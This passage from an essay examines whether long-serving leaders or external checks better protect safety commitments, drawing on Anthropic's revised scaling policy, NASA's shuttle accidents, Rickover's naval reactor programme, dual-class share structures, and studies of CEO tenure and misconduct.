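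Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks to TIME that Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* quotes. Anthropic's reasoning in Version 3.0 is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this had not yet happened.

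These arguments support different conclusions. Kaplan's argument is the competition view, and it would no longer hold if every rival had to pause too. The distortion Karnofsky describes would affect even a company with no rivals, because people who will lose something by finding a danger have a reason not to find it. Karnofsky also relies on competition, since he opposed slowing down partly because others would not, but he said the change was mainly about design flaws.

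### What the critics answered

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to the withdrawal of the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises, and listed a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those it had abandoned. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and had told the commenter to hold the company to it. If so, people trusted the company, and perhaps helped it, in return for a commitment it later withdrew, which is what the 30 in the earlier example represents.

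Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but maintains that the company could always revise the policy and that its duty to pause unilaterally was only implied. Anthropic's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with the word "implied". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early statement on the policy, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the first version as committing the company to pause.

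Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he did not feel betrayed because he had never had the slightest faith in the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted him and asked where he had called it empty in advance. The timing matters because time inconsistency is a theory about what people can foresee. A prediction in 2023 that Anthropic would drop the pause as it neared the higher thresholds would be better evidence for the theory than a statement in 2026 that the result was unsurprising.

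Futurism objected that a company which cannot control its competitors can still lead by example, and that political climates change. Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement has another weakness. If staff feel pressure to declare a capability absent, the company could relieve it by giving the decision to somebody who loses nothing when training stops. Version 3.0 instead makes the consequences milder and leaves the decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Karnofsky replied that few organisations have the expertise and independence to review such sensitive material, and that a careless reviewer could do real damage. That explains why outside review was difficult to arrange in February 2026, but it doesn't show that the milder rule protects the public as well as the old one did.

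### Erosion or correction?

Anthropic published its reasons, and several are specific enough to check, which supports seeing the change as a correction. Outsiders can ask whether the biology tests are ambiguous and whether security against state attackers is impossible. The argument about rivals supports that view much less. Anthropic knew about rivals in 2023, mentioned them in the policy and promised not to use their models as an excuse. The only new element was that the time to act on that promise was nearer.

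Whether the new policy protects as well as the old one depends on the clause, and nothing equally protective replaced the duty to pause. In version 3.0, the goals that now drive Anthropic's safety work are "not hard commitments". The company now promises a delay only in narrow conditions, and its duty to delay while it leads lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. By the definition used here, the duty to pause eroded. Karnofsky could answer that nobody would have kept the old promise, so the public lost nothing. But he also credits the old policy with better protection against misuse, so it had some effect on behaviour even if the company would never have paused.

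Reporting improved, because Risk Reports cover models that the company uses internally and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the trust must both approve any heavy reliance on rivals' conduct, which is a stronger requirement than the consultation it replaced. These clauses look like corrections. Some evidence also suggests that goals without penalties can work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early, though Anthropic both chose that goal and judged that it had met it.

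The timing suggests erosion but doesn't prove it. Anthropic changed the rule just before it expected the higher requirements to apply, and said openly that the timing was deliberate. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. Futurism noted that American officials were at the same time threatening a $200 million Pentagon contract over Anthropic's limits on military use. That dispute can't have started the rewrite, because Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025 and Anthropic didn't sign the contract until that summer.

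The approval of the change is also evidence of erosion, because the company that would have borne the cost of a pause released itself from the commitment. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises TIME's report. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board only has to consult the trust.

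Anthropic has since revised the policy much more often. It made four revisions in the 29 months ending with version 3.0. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more by 26 May 2026, and the policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Karnofsky had wanted changes to meet less resistance, and they evidently did. Frequent revision helps a company fix mistakes, but it also makes each loosening easier to miss.

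### Would a new leader have done the same?

The stated reasons fit the competition view well, but tenure may also have mattered. The same founders have run Anthropic since 2021, so nobody knows what a new leader would have done with the 2023 promise. The closest thing to evidence is that Karnofsky, the main advocate of the change, began pushing for it about a month after he joined full-time. However, he had advised the company before that, and founders still had to agree.

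Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A strict version of the competition view would not predict this. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

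Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Strictly speaking, he wasn't wrong, because by November the policy no longer contained a general duty to pause. A company also gives up less by holding back a release than by stopping training, since it can keep improving its models and using them internally. Still, rivals did not make restraint impossible, and people who trust long-serving leaders can reasonably count the pause as evidence for their view.

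### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Anthropic's change was a dated, documented decision. Safety practice can also weaken while the rules stay the same and everybody believes they are following them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

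Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each joint had a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, to seal it. Many people concluded afterwards that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan went through the records of earlier decisions about the joint and found a pattern that repeated itself over several years:

1. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as a ring damaged by hot gas.
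2. They formally acknowledged that the risk was greater than they had thought.
3. They examined the evidence.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, and recorded why.
5. The shuttle flew, and came back safely.

The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they ran tests and concluded that a ring with considerably deeper damage would still seal. There was also a second ring as a backup. These were reasonable grounds for flying again, but from then on engineers compared new damage with the amount they had already accepted instead of with the design.

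The evidence of danger grew in 1985. After a cold launch that January, engineers found soot where hot gas had blown past the first ring. In April, the gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

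Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It differs from a leader weighing p × L against c, because in her account nobody decided that a broken rule was worth the risk. Production pressure still mattered. NASA had promised far more flights a year than it could manage, so engineers had to justify any delay with firm numbers, and on the evening before the launch they had mostly scattered observations and a strong suspicion. Some information was also lost on its way up the hierarchy, so senior managers heard more about the conclusion than about the doubts.

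Challenger is imperfect evidence that tenure doesn't matter. NASA changed administrators more than once between the first worrying tests of the booster joint, in 1977, and the accident. But the centre that managed the boosters had kept the same director, William Lucas, since 1974, so someone who blames long tenure could point to him.

### Why work moves towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, the staff are overworked; and if it crosses the third, there is an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look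 for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push it towards the accident boundary.

The organisation knows its costs and workload, because it sees the accounts every month and its staff complain. It usually can't see how close it is to an accident. Rasmussen thought backup protections made the danger harder to see, since nothing visible happens when one of them fails. The second O-ring reassured NASA's engineers in this way.

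The company that promised four weeks of outside testing could lose more than half of that time through small cuts. Suppose each release gets 10 per cent less testing time than the one before. The first gets 28 days and the eighth gets about 13, although no single cut exceeds three days. A chief executive who arrives after the fourth release finds a 20-day test in use and four launches without a disaster that appear to support it. Replacing the leader doesn't restore the missing days unless the new one goes back to the original promise and asks what happened to it.

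The model fits many accidents, perhaps too easily. It doesn't predict how fast work will migrate or where the boundary lies, so after any accident an investigator can conclude that the work had migrated. A good test of it against the claim about tenure would be an organisation that had an accident and changed its leaders but remained under the same pressures.

### Columbia, seventeen years later

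NASA comes close to that. On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had been falling since the first flight. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found evidence of it on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures. Because shuttles had come home safely despite the foam, managers saw the damage as something to repair between flights. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them.

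The board concluded that several failings from Challenger's time had returned: too little concern about departures from expected performance, a safety organisation that stayed silent, and schedule pressure. In both cases, engineers with doubts had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

Four administrators led NASA between the Challenger and Columbia accidents: James Fletcher, Richard Truly, Daniel Goldin and Sean O'Keefe, who had been in the job for little more than a year when Columbia was lost. NASA tolerated foam loss under all four, which is hard to explain if drift depends on one leader staying too long. However, Goldin served for almost ten years, longer than any other administrator, and oversaw deep cuts to the shuttle workforce. NASA's history shows that drift can outlast a leader, but not whether a long-serving leader speeds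 it up.

The two accidents are also not independent pieces of evidence. Vaughan joined the investigation's staff and helped write the chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger, so the report could be expected to find her pattern again. Its emphasis on culture depends partly on her interpretation, though the facts about the foam, the refused images and the waivers do not.

NASA's experience also suggests that competition is not the only source of pressure on safety. At the time of the Challenger accident, the shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. The American government took the shuttle out of that business in 1986, so it had no such rival by the time of the Columbia accident in 2003. The pressure then came from a shrinking budget and a fixed date in February 2004 for completing part of the International Space Station. If the same is true of AI companies,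 an agreement that bound every competitor would remove some of the pressure on safety commitments, but pressure from investors, customers and launch dates would remain.

### The missing technical authority

Supporters of external checks can fairly reply that NASA changed its administrators but never gave anyone outside the shuttle programme the power to block its decisions. The managers responsible for launching on time could also grant exceptions to the safety requirements, and the programme funded much of the safety staff meant to question them. The commission that investigated Challenger had called for an independent safety organisation. NASA set up a new office at its headquarters, but the Columbia board found that this office had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety work. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would control the requirements and decide on every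 exception, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

On this reading, the lack of a check, rather than a leader's long tenure, explains both accidents. That supports the part of the claim about external checks but weakens the part about long-serving leaders. The reading fits what happened at Anthropic, where the people who would have had to pause also decided whether the rule still applied.

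NASA had outside oversight. A safety advisory panel had existed since the late 1960s, but the administrator appointed its members and it could only advise. Congress and the White House had real power over the agency, and they mostly used it to cut the budget and press for results. Congress would count as an external check under the four tests set out earlier, yet it added to the pressure. A body meant to protect a safety commitment therefore needs to be independent of schedule pressure as well as of the leaders.

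The technical authority that the board proposed would have been independent of the shuttle's managers but not of the administrator, who ran the whole agency. NASA created a version of it after 2003 and flew 22 more shuttle missions without losing a crew. That record is weak evidence of improvement, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 safely. Better evidence came in July 2005, when foam broke off again on the first flight after Columbia. The shuttle returned safely, as it had many times before, but NASA still grounded the fleet for a year.

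## The case that long-serving leaders protect commitments

People who trust long-serving leaders think turnover helps erode safety commitments. They argue that a new leader arrives without knowing why a rule exists, has a few years to show results, and may leave before anyone finds out whether the rule mattered. NASA, for example, had four leaders between the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and foam kept falling off the fuel tank under all four.

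Dave Rebbitt, a safety consultant, argued in EHS Today's *Shortened CEO and Executive Tenure Affects Workplace Safety* (2015) that building a safety system takes years, so chief executives who expect to leave soon prefer quick measures, such as protective equipment that the company can buy and hand out within days. He had seen companies become so absorbed in an awareness campaign that their working safety system almost collapsed. He offered experience rather than data, and conceded that chief executives who stay too long can lose touch. Some statistical evidence also links powerful chief executives to fewer workplace injuries.

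A company may also be more likely to keep a public promise while the founder who made it is still in charge, because the founder has to explain any retreat to the people who believed it. A successor inherits the promise as written policy, and an investor may notice only its cost. Anthropic appeals to this idea in its prospectus, which calls the co-founders stewards of the company's mission.

### Two theories of what leaders want

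Agency theory assumes that a chief executive, hired to act for the owners, will put self-interest first when their interests conflict, so the owners need to monitor the executive or tie pay to results. The earlier comparison of p × L with c is a model of this kind. Stewardship theory assumes a different motive. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) contrasts agency theory's opportunistic person with someone who is trustworthy and puts the organisation first. Kuppelwieser (2011), in a review of stewardship research, adds that stewards feel responsible for the future.

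The earlier model left out the value that leaders place on keeping their word. With that value written as s, the leader keeps the promise if

p × L + s > c

If s is greater than c, the leader keeps the promise even when nobody could ever detect a breach.

The theories have conflicting implications for oversight. Davis and colleagues argue that close control can damage a steward's motivation. Suppose that in the earlier example of the unchecked company, where p is 0.2, L is 100 and c is 60, s is 45. The left-hand side is 65, which exceeds c, so the leader keeps the promise. The board then hires an inspector who sees very little, which raises p only to 0.3. The leader resents the distrust and cares less about the promise, so s falls to 25. The left-hand side drops to 55, and the leader breaks the promise. A better inspector, who raised p to 0.7, would bring it to 95 even with s at 25. With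 these invented numbers, weak oversight is worse than none, but strong oversight is better than either.

Donaldson and Davis, in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991), tested both theories on companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. Agency theory predicts that shareholders do worse under this arrangement, because the chief executive leads the board that is meant to supervise the role. The results did not support that prediction and gave some support to stewardship theory. But the test measured shareholder returns rather than safety commitments, and holding two jobs at once is different from staying in one for decades.

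Staying in office is not enough to make someone a steward under either theory. Long-serving leaders may be more committed because the uncommitted left earlier, or because years in one place deepened their attachment. A board still has to guess how committed its leader is, and it learns very little about this until keeping the promise requires a serious sacrifice.

### Rickover's three decades

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is probably the best case for stewardship, because its leader stayed for decades and the hazard was severe. By 1949, Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, was running the effort to put reactors in ships, and he left on 31 January 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology, and combined their staffs into one organisation, Naval Reactors.

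Rickover was willing to accept delays. In September 1954 a steam pipe burst during a dockside test of Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. The shipyard had fitted weaker pipe than the design required, and nobody could be sure where else it had done so. Rickover had the suspect piping replaced, and Nautilus did not go to sea under nuclear power until January 1955. A leader with a year left in the job might have replaced only the burst pipe to avoid a delay.

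Rickover also controlled who ran the reactors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, the programme's distinguishing feature was its care in selecting and training people, and stories about his notorious interviews have given a distorted picture of it. Trainees practised on working reactors on land before they operated one at sea. Rickover taught that people could share responsibility without reducing their own portion of it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

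The programme treated small faults very differently from how NASA treated its damaged O-rings. Congress's audit office, GAO (1991), found that any departure from normal reactor operation led to an incident report, which stayed open until the contractor had corrected the problem. At the Idaho site, inspectors recorded 199 radiological deficiencies in one month of 1989. Nearly all were minor, and contractors told GAO that they concentrated on minor faults to avoid major ones. This practice works against the normalisation of deviance because people don't get used to faults they have to fix. However, GAO observed it seven years after Rickover left, so it is better evidence about the organisation he built than about his own conduct.

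### How good the safety record is

The American Nuclear Society says the Navy has safely steamed more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. GAO's findings are more informative because its staff could look for failures. They reviewed over 1,700 incident reports from the land-based reactors and found that no reactor had ever had an accident that damaged its fuel. Exposure records going back to 1967 contained no evidence that anyone in the programme had exceeded the federal limit of 5 rem of radiation a year.

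"Safely steamed" refers to the reactors, and the Navy lost two nuclear submarines during Rickover's time, Thresher in 1963 with 129 people aboard and Scorpion in 1968 with 99. Investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. But Thresher's reactor probably shut down after flooding began, leaving the submarine without the power to drive to the surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so crews could restart a reactor faster.

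The record is also weaker on waste. Until 1978, Knolls, one of the programme's two laboratories, and its nearby reactor site buried acids, solvents and other chemicals in landfills. Bettis, the other laboratory, had contaminated groundwater, though officials said nobody nearby drank it. GAO judged the programme's practices in 1991 to be adequate and treated these problems as left over from earlier years, but Rickover ran the programme for much of that time.

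The US and Soviet navies were in the same arms race, but their reactor safety records differed in ways that are hard to explain by competition alone. Soviet submarines had several serious reactor accidents. A coolant leak on K-19 in 1961 killed eight of its crew within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985 killed ten. The two countries differed in many ways besides Rickover's leadership, including money, reactor design and openness, so the comparison can't show how much he contributed. It does suggest that organisations under similar pressure can keep very different safety standards.

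Agency theory can explain much of Rickover's behaviour too. A reactor accident in an American harbour might have ended the programme he had spent his life building, so he had a great deal to lose from one. He also had no customers who would switch to a rival if a submarine was late. Safety mostly served his ambitions, so a leader without a steward's motives might have made many of the same decisions. By contrast, an AI company that delays a release can lose revenue at once, while the harm from a dangerous model may fall mainly on other people.

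### Who was checking Naval Reactors

Rickover's case is strong evidence against the claim only if he faced no outside checks. GAO described his programme as historically exempt from most oversight, and independent nuclear regulators had no authority over it. But several other bodies could inspect it or act on what they learned.

| Outside body | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
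| Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, until 1977 | Regular testimony, some of it behind closed doors | Draft legislation and review the budget |
| Presidents and Navy secretaries | Reports from inside the government | Replace Rickover |
| AEC regulatory staff, until the mid-1970s | Safety information on naval reactors | Review safety, within the agency that also employed Rickover |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from 1975 | Designs that Naval Reactors chose to submit | Comment, with no power to stop a reactor |
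| GAO | Records, sites and staff, when it investigated | Publish findings |
| Environmental regulators, active by the late 1980s | Laboratories and land-based reactor sites | Cite breaches of environmental law |

On paper, the AEC review was more than a formality. The AEC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in *Review of "Section 91.b." Reactors* (1966) that naval reactors had a clear arrangement for safety review, while responsibility for other military reactors was hard to identify. It wanted the AEC to review all military reactors because the Defense Department's own safety groups were effectively in-house. The same objection applies, less strongly, to a review of Rickover's reactors by another part of the AEC.

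Congress came closest to meeting the four tests for an external check. Rickover did not appoint the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and could not abolish it, and the committee had considerable power and access to secret information. But the committee admired him. Its *Review of Naval Reactor Program and Admiral Rickover Award* (1959) records hearings on reactor safety at which it also presented him with a medal, aboard one of his submarines. Congress had already helped to entrench him in 1953, when the Navy had twice passed him over for promotion and he faced compulsory retirement, and senators pressed the Navy to promote him.

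Ordinary employees could sometimes have their concerns examined by people outside the programme. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos dust. For its 1991 review, GAO wrote to more than 4,000 people at Knolls and its subcontractors and offered to meet them at weekends or after work. It found no basis for allegations of unsafe conditions. Reviews like these make it less likely that the programme's record looks good only because there were no observers.

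Nobody watched Rickover nearly as closely as he watched others. In 1985 the Navy reprimanded him for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 over 16 years from General Dynamics, a submarine builder whose work he supervised. He said they had never affected his decisions. The gifts show that a leader who was strict with everyone else could go unexamined for a long time, though they don't show that he relaxed a safety standard.

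After Rickover reached the normal retirement age in the 1960s, he needed a new appointment every two years, and in 1981 the Reagan administration decided not to give him another. His career is therefore good evidence that a safety commitment can survive a long tenure, but much weaker evidence about leaders whom nobody can remove.

### Eight years for his successors

On 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order on how the naval nuclear propulsion programme would be run. The order gives the director an eight-year term and requires the president to approve the appointment. The secretaries of energy and the Navy can end or extend the term if both agree (Reagan Library, 1982). Congress made the order law on 19 October 1984 (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012) and moved the provision to another part of the code in December 2025 (Counsel Stack, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion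 Program*, 2025).

The order's stated purpose was to preserve the programme's existing structure and practices. It left the director in charge of design, training and operation, with the power to set and enforce the programme's safety standards. The main change was to the length of the term, which became eight years. Rickover, in his later years, had to be reappointed every two. Eight years is unusually long for a military post, so the director still has time to learn the job and live with the results of earlier decisions.

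Seven directors have followed Rickover, and the programme has kept its record of avoiding reactor accidents. Admiral William Houston, the current director, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). Supporters of stewardship can credit Rickover with building an organisation that no longer needed him. But if he did, the commitment did not depend on keeping him in office, and the years since 1982 support fixed terms at least as well as indefinite ones.

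### Shares that keep founders in charge

Company founders usually protect themselves from removal by controlling votes. In a company with dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, ten with ten votes each and ten with one vote each, and the public owns the other 80, with one vote each. The founder has 110 of the 190 votes, or 58 per cent, but owns only 20 per cent of the company.

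Defenders argue that voting control lets a founder make decisions that investors would punish in the short run. When Google listed in 2004, its founders told investors that its dual-class structure would help managers take a long-term approach. The same protection could let a founder hold back an unsafe product. Anthropic's founders, for example, now control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. But voting control protects any decision the founder makes, including one to drop a safety commitment.

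In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control can be valuable at first, but argue that its benefits fade as the founder's original vision comes true or goes out of date, while its costs grow. If the founder in the example sells the ten ordinary shares, their stake falls to 10 per cent, but they keep control with 53 per cent of the votes. They then bear only ten cents of each dollar that a bad decision costs the company, down from twenty.

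They therefore propose an expiry clause, often called a sunset, under which every share would carry one vote after a set number of years unless the other shareholders agreed to extend the founder's control. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, asked Nasdaq to require expiry within seven years of listing, with a possible extension of up to seven more. Sharfman (2019), in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures*, opposes making such clauses compulsory. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* warns that forcing a company to equalise its votes too early could remove a founder's protection while the company still benefits from it.

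### What happens as dual-class companies age

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) tested the idea on American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. It matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that were in the same industry and had listed within two years of them. It then compared their Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20, which was 14 per cent higher than the single-class average of 2.81.

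The table gives their estimates for the matched companies after they adjusted for other differences, such as debt and research spending.

| Time since listing | Difference in Tobin's Q for dual-class companies |
|---|---|
| End of listing year | About 0.30 higher |
| Years 2 to 4 | 0.10 to 0.20 higher |
| Years 5 and 6 | About 0.10 higher |
| Years 7 and 8 | Lower |
| Year 9 onwards | About 0.20 lower |

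The turning point is uncertain, because in two of three further tests the dual-class companies fell behind only from the ninth year. Their early advantage was greatest where a relatively young founder still helped run the company, which supports the case for protecting founders at the start. Companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened after listing fell relatively sharply in value, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would expect.

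Cremers and colleagues warn that companies choose their own share structure, so the structure may not have caused the pattern. Highly valued companies may be able to insist on dual-class shares, and their valuations may then fall back toward the average. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, offers some evidence against a simple return to the average. Dual-class companies that began with a premium lost it over six to nine years, but those that began at a discount did not recover.

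None of this measures safety. A founder who spent heavily on testing, or refused to sell a dangerous product, might lower the company's market value by keeping a commitment. The discount in older companies could include some such cases, although nothing in the study suggests they are common.

The findings on how long control lasts are easier to apply to safety. Only about 20 per cent of the dual-class companies gave every share equal votes within ten years of listing, and the rate at which they made this change eventually fell as they aged. Eight years after listing, 88 per cent of the founders who had been managers at the start still held a leadership post or a board seat in the dual-class companies, compared with 76 per cent in the single-class companies. A founder who no longer protects a safety commitment well is therefore unlikely to give up control voluntarily.

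### Trusting a leader to stay good

Supporters of long-serving leaders and supporters of outside checks can agree that Rickover was good for reactor safety. They disagree about whether an organisation can keep the benefits of such a leader without depending on that person staying good. An expiry clause and the Navy's eight-year term are both meant to make this possible by giving the leader wide authority for years and letting somebody else decide whether to extend it. In a company, however, shareholders would vote on the extension, and they might remove a founder because a safety commitment was costing them money.

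Suppose a leader who is certainly committed to safety has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing that commitment. The chance that the leader has lost it is about 18 per cent after ten years and about 49 per cent after 33. But a new leader may be uncommitted from the start. If one in ten is, replacing the current leader becomes the safer choice only from the sixth year. If the annual risk were 0.5 per cent, replacement would not become safer for more than twenty years. An outside body that could detect the loss of commitment and remove the leader would make it unnecessary to set a replacement date in advance.

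Nobody knows how often leaders break safety commitments, but people who trust long-serving leaders would say it happens less as leaders gain experience. Ten years of kept promises would be good evidence for that, if someone outside had been able to check that the leader kept them.

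## What studies of companies and mayors find about long tenure

Researchers have studied how leaders' tenure relates to bank misconduct, corporate fraud, company value and the price that towns pay for public works. Others have compared workplace injuries under chief executives with different kinds of power. Nobody has counted how often leaders break safety commitments at each stage of their tenure, and the outcomes that have been studied are not quite the same. Fraud, for example, is illegal and leaders have to hide it, while an AI company can often weaken its own safety policy openly and legally. But these studies cover thousands of companies and towns, whereas the AI record covers few companies and only a few years.

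### Misconduct at banks

*CEO tenure and corporate misconduct* (Altunbaş, Thornton and Uymaz, 2018) is the most direct test of tenure against misconduct. It uses a probit model to estimate how the chance of misconduct at US banks changes with a bank's circumstances. Misconduct was more likely when the chief executive had served relatively long and when the bank's balance sheet was relatively poor. Large, independent boards could reduce misconduct but not prevent it.

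The result for balance sheets gives some support to people who blame outside pressure, since a bank in financial trouble has more to gain from breaking a rule. The result for boards is harder to interpret. If the claim about unchecked leaders is right, long tenure should do less damage under a strong board than under a weak one. But strong boards would also mitigate misconduct without preventing it if they reduced it equally under new and long-serving chief executives. They would then be useful, but long tenure would be no more dangerous without them.

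Banks also have government supervisors, which most AI companies lack. Long tenure was associated with misconduct even under this supervision, so outside inspection evidently doesn't remove the problem. However, researchers can only study misconduct that somebody found, and supervisors may look harder at banks they already distrust.

### Executives and directors who owe the leader their jobs

How long a chief executive serves may matter less than what they do in that time. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015) followed 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and identified 309 cases of fraud in which the chief executive was a named respondent. For each company and year, they calculated the share of the four other top executives, and the share of the directors, appointed during the current chief executive's tenure.

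These shares rise with time, so Khanna and colleagues controlled for tenure throughout. In effect, they compared chief executives who had served equally long but had different numbers of their own appointees around them. For example, two might both be in their sixth year, one having appointed one of the top four and the other all four.

The table shows the size of the differences reported in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015). Each row compares a company where the whole group arrived under the current chief executive with one where none of the group did.

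| Group appointed during the chief executive's tenure | Likelihood of fraud | Likelihood that someone detects it |
|---|---|---|
| All four top executives | 20 per cent higher | 12 per cent lower |
| All directors | 19 per cent higher | 14 per cent lower |

The second column of figures is surprising at first, because nobody can observe undetected frauds. Let F be the chance that a company commits fraud and D the chance that someone detects a given fraud. The public record shows only the product, F × D. If 5 per cent of companies have a known fraud, perhaps 10 per cent committed one and half of those were caught, or perhaps 20 per cent did and a quarter were caught.

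Khanna and colleagues therefore estimated two equations together, one for committing fraud and one for getting caught. This works best when some factors affect only one of the two. For instance, a sudden fall in a company's share price may attract investigators to a fraud that began years earlier, but it can't have influenced the decision to begin. The researchers can then use how known fraud varies with each kind of factor to estimate F and D separately. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, though, and there is no list of undetected frauds to check them against.

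Separating fraud committed from fraud detected matters a great deal in practice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 companies whose chief executives appointed none of the top four commit 100 frauds, and that investigators find half of them. If the percentages in the table apply proportionally, 1,000 companies whose chief executives appointed all four would commit 120 frauds, and investigators would find 44 per cent of them, or about 53. Somebody who counted only known frauds would compare 53 with 50 and conclude that the appointments hardly mattered, although the second group committed a fifth more fraud.

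Appointees also reduced the penalty for getting caught, because boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after discovering a fraud. Both p and L therefore fall in the earlier model, which compares p × L with c. Ties through a shared university, former employer or social club had no significant effect. This suggests that the effect comes from owing someone a job rather than simply knowing them.

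Cause and effect could still be the other way round, since a chief executive who plans a fraud might first bring in loyal colleagues. In a summary of an earlier version of *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014) report that the relationship held when they tested for this. They used the remoteness of a company's headquarters and deaths among executives and directors, which create vacancies for reasons unrelated to fraud. The deaths are more convincing, because a remote headquarters might also be harder for investigators to watch.

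Of the checks Khanna and colleagues examined, only an independent audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, helped to counteract the effect. The other standard forms of monitoring seemed rather ineffective. This fits the idea that a check needs access to the relevant facts. The nearest equivalent at an AI company might be a safety committee that can talk directly to the people who run the tests, though that is an analogy rather than a finding.

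The results may also be out of date. Long points out that the large reporting frauds in the sample began before the 2002 Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened American rules on auditing and financial reporting.

### Injuries under powerful chief executives

*Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, 2021) is more closely related to physical safety than studies of fraud are. It uses 31,924 establishment-year observations from 2002 to 2011. Each observation covers one workplace, such as a factory, in one year, so a factory that appears in the data for five years counts five times.

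Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* describes how researchers measured four kinds of power. Chief executives had structural power if they also chaired the board, ownership power if they had founded the company, and prestige power if they had attended an Ivy League university. Expertise power was the chief executive's share of the words executives spoke on conference calls.

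Workplaces had 1.75 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees when the chief executive also chaired the board, according to Safety+Health. That is 17 to 18 fewer cases at a site with 1,000 employees. Workplaces also had fewer injuries under chief executives with expertise power, but more under founders. Sites far from headquarters tended to have more injuries, but this gap was smaller when the chief executive chaired the board.

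None of the four measures is tenure. By the structural measure, a new chief executive who also chairs the board has full power, and one who has run the company for twenty years under a separate chair has none. Structural power and tenure are probably related, because boards often appoint a successful chief executive as chair. But a study of who chairs the board can't show what happens between a leader's second year and twelfth.

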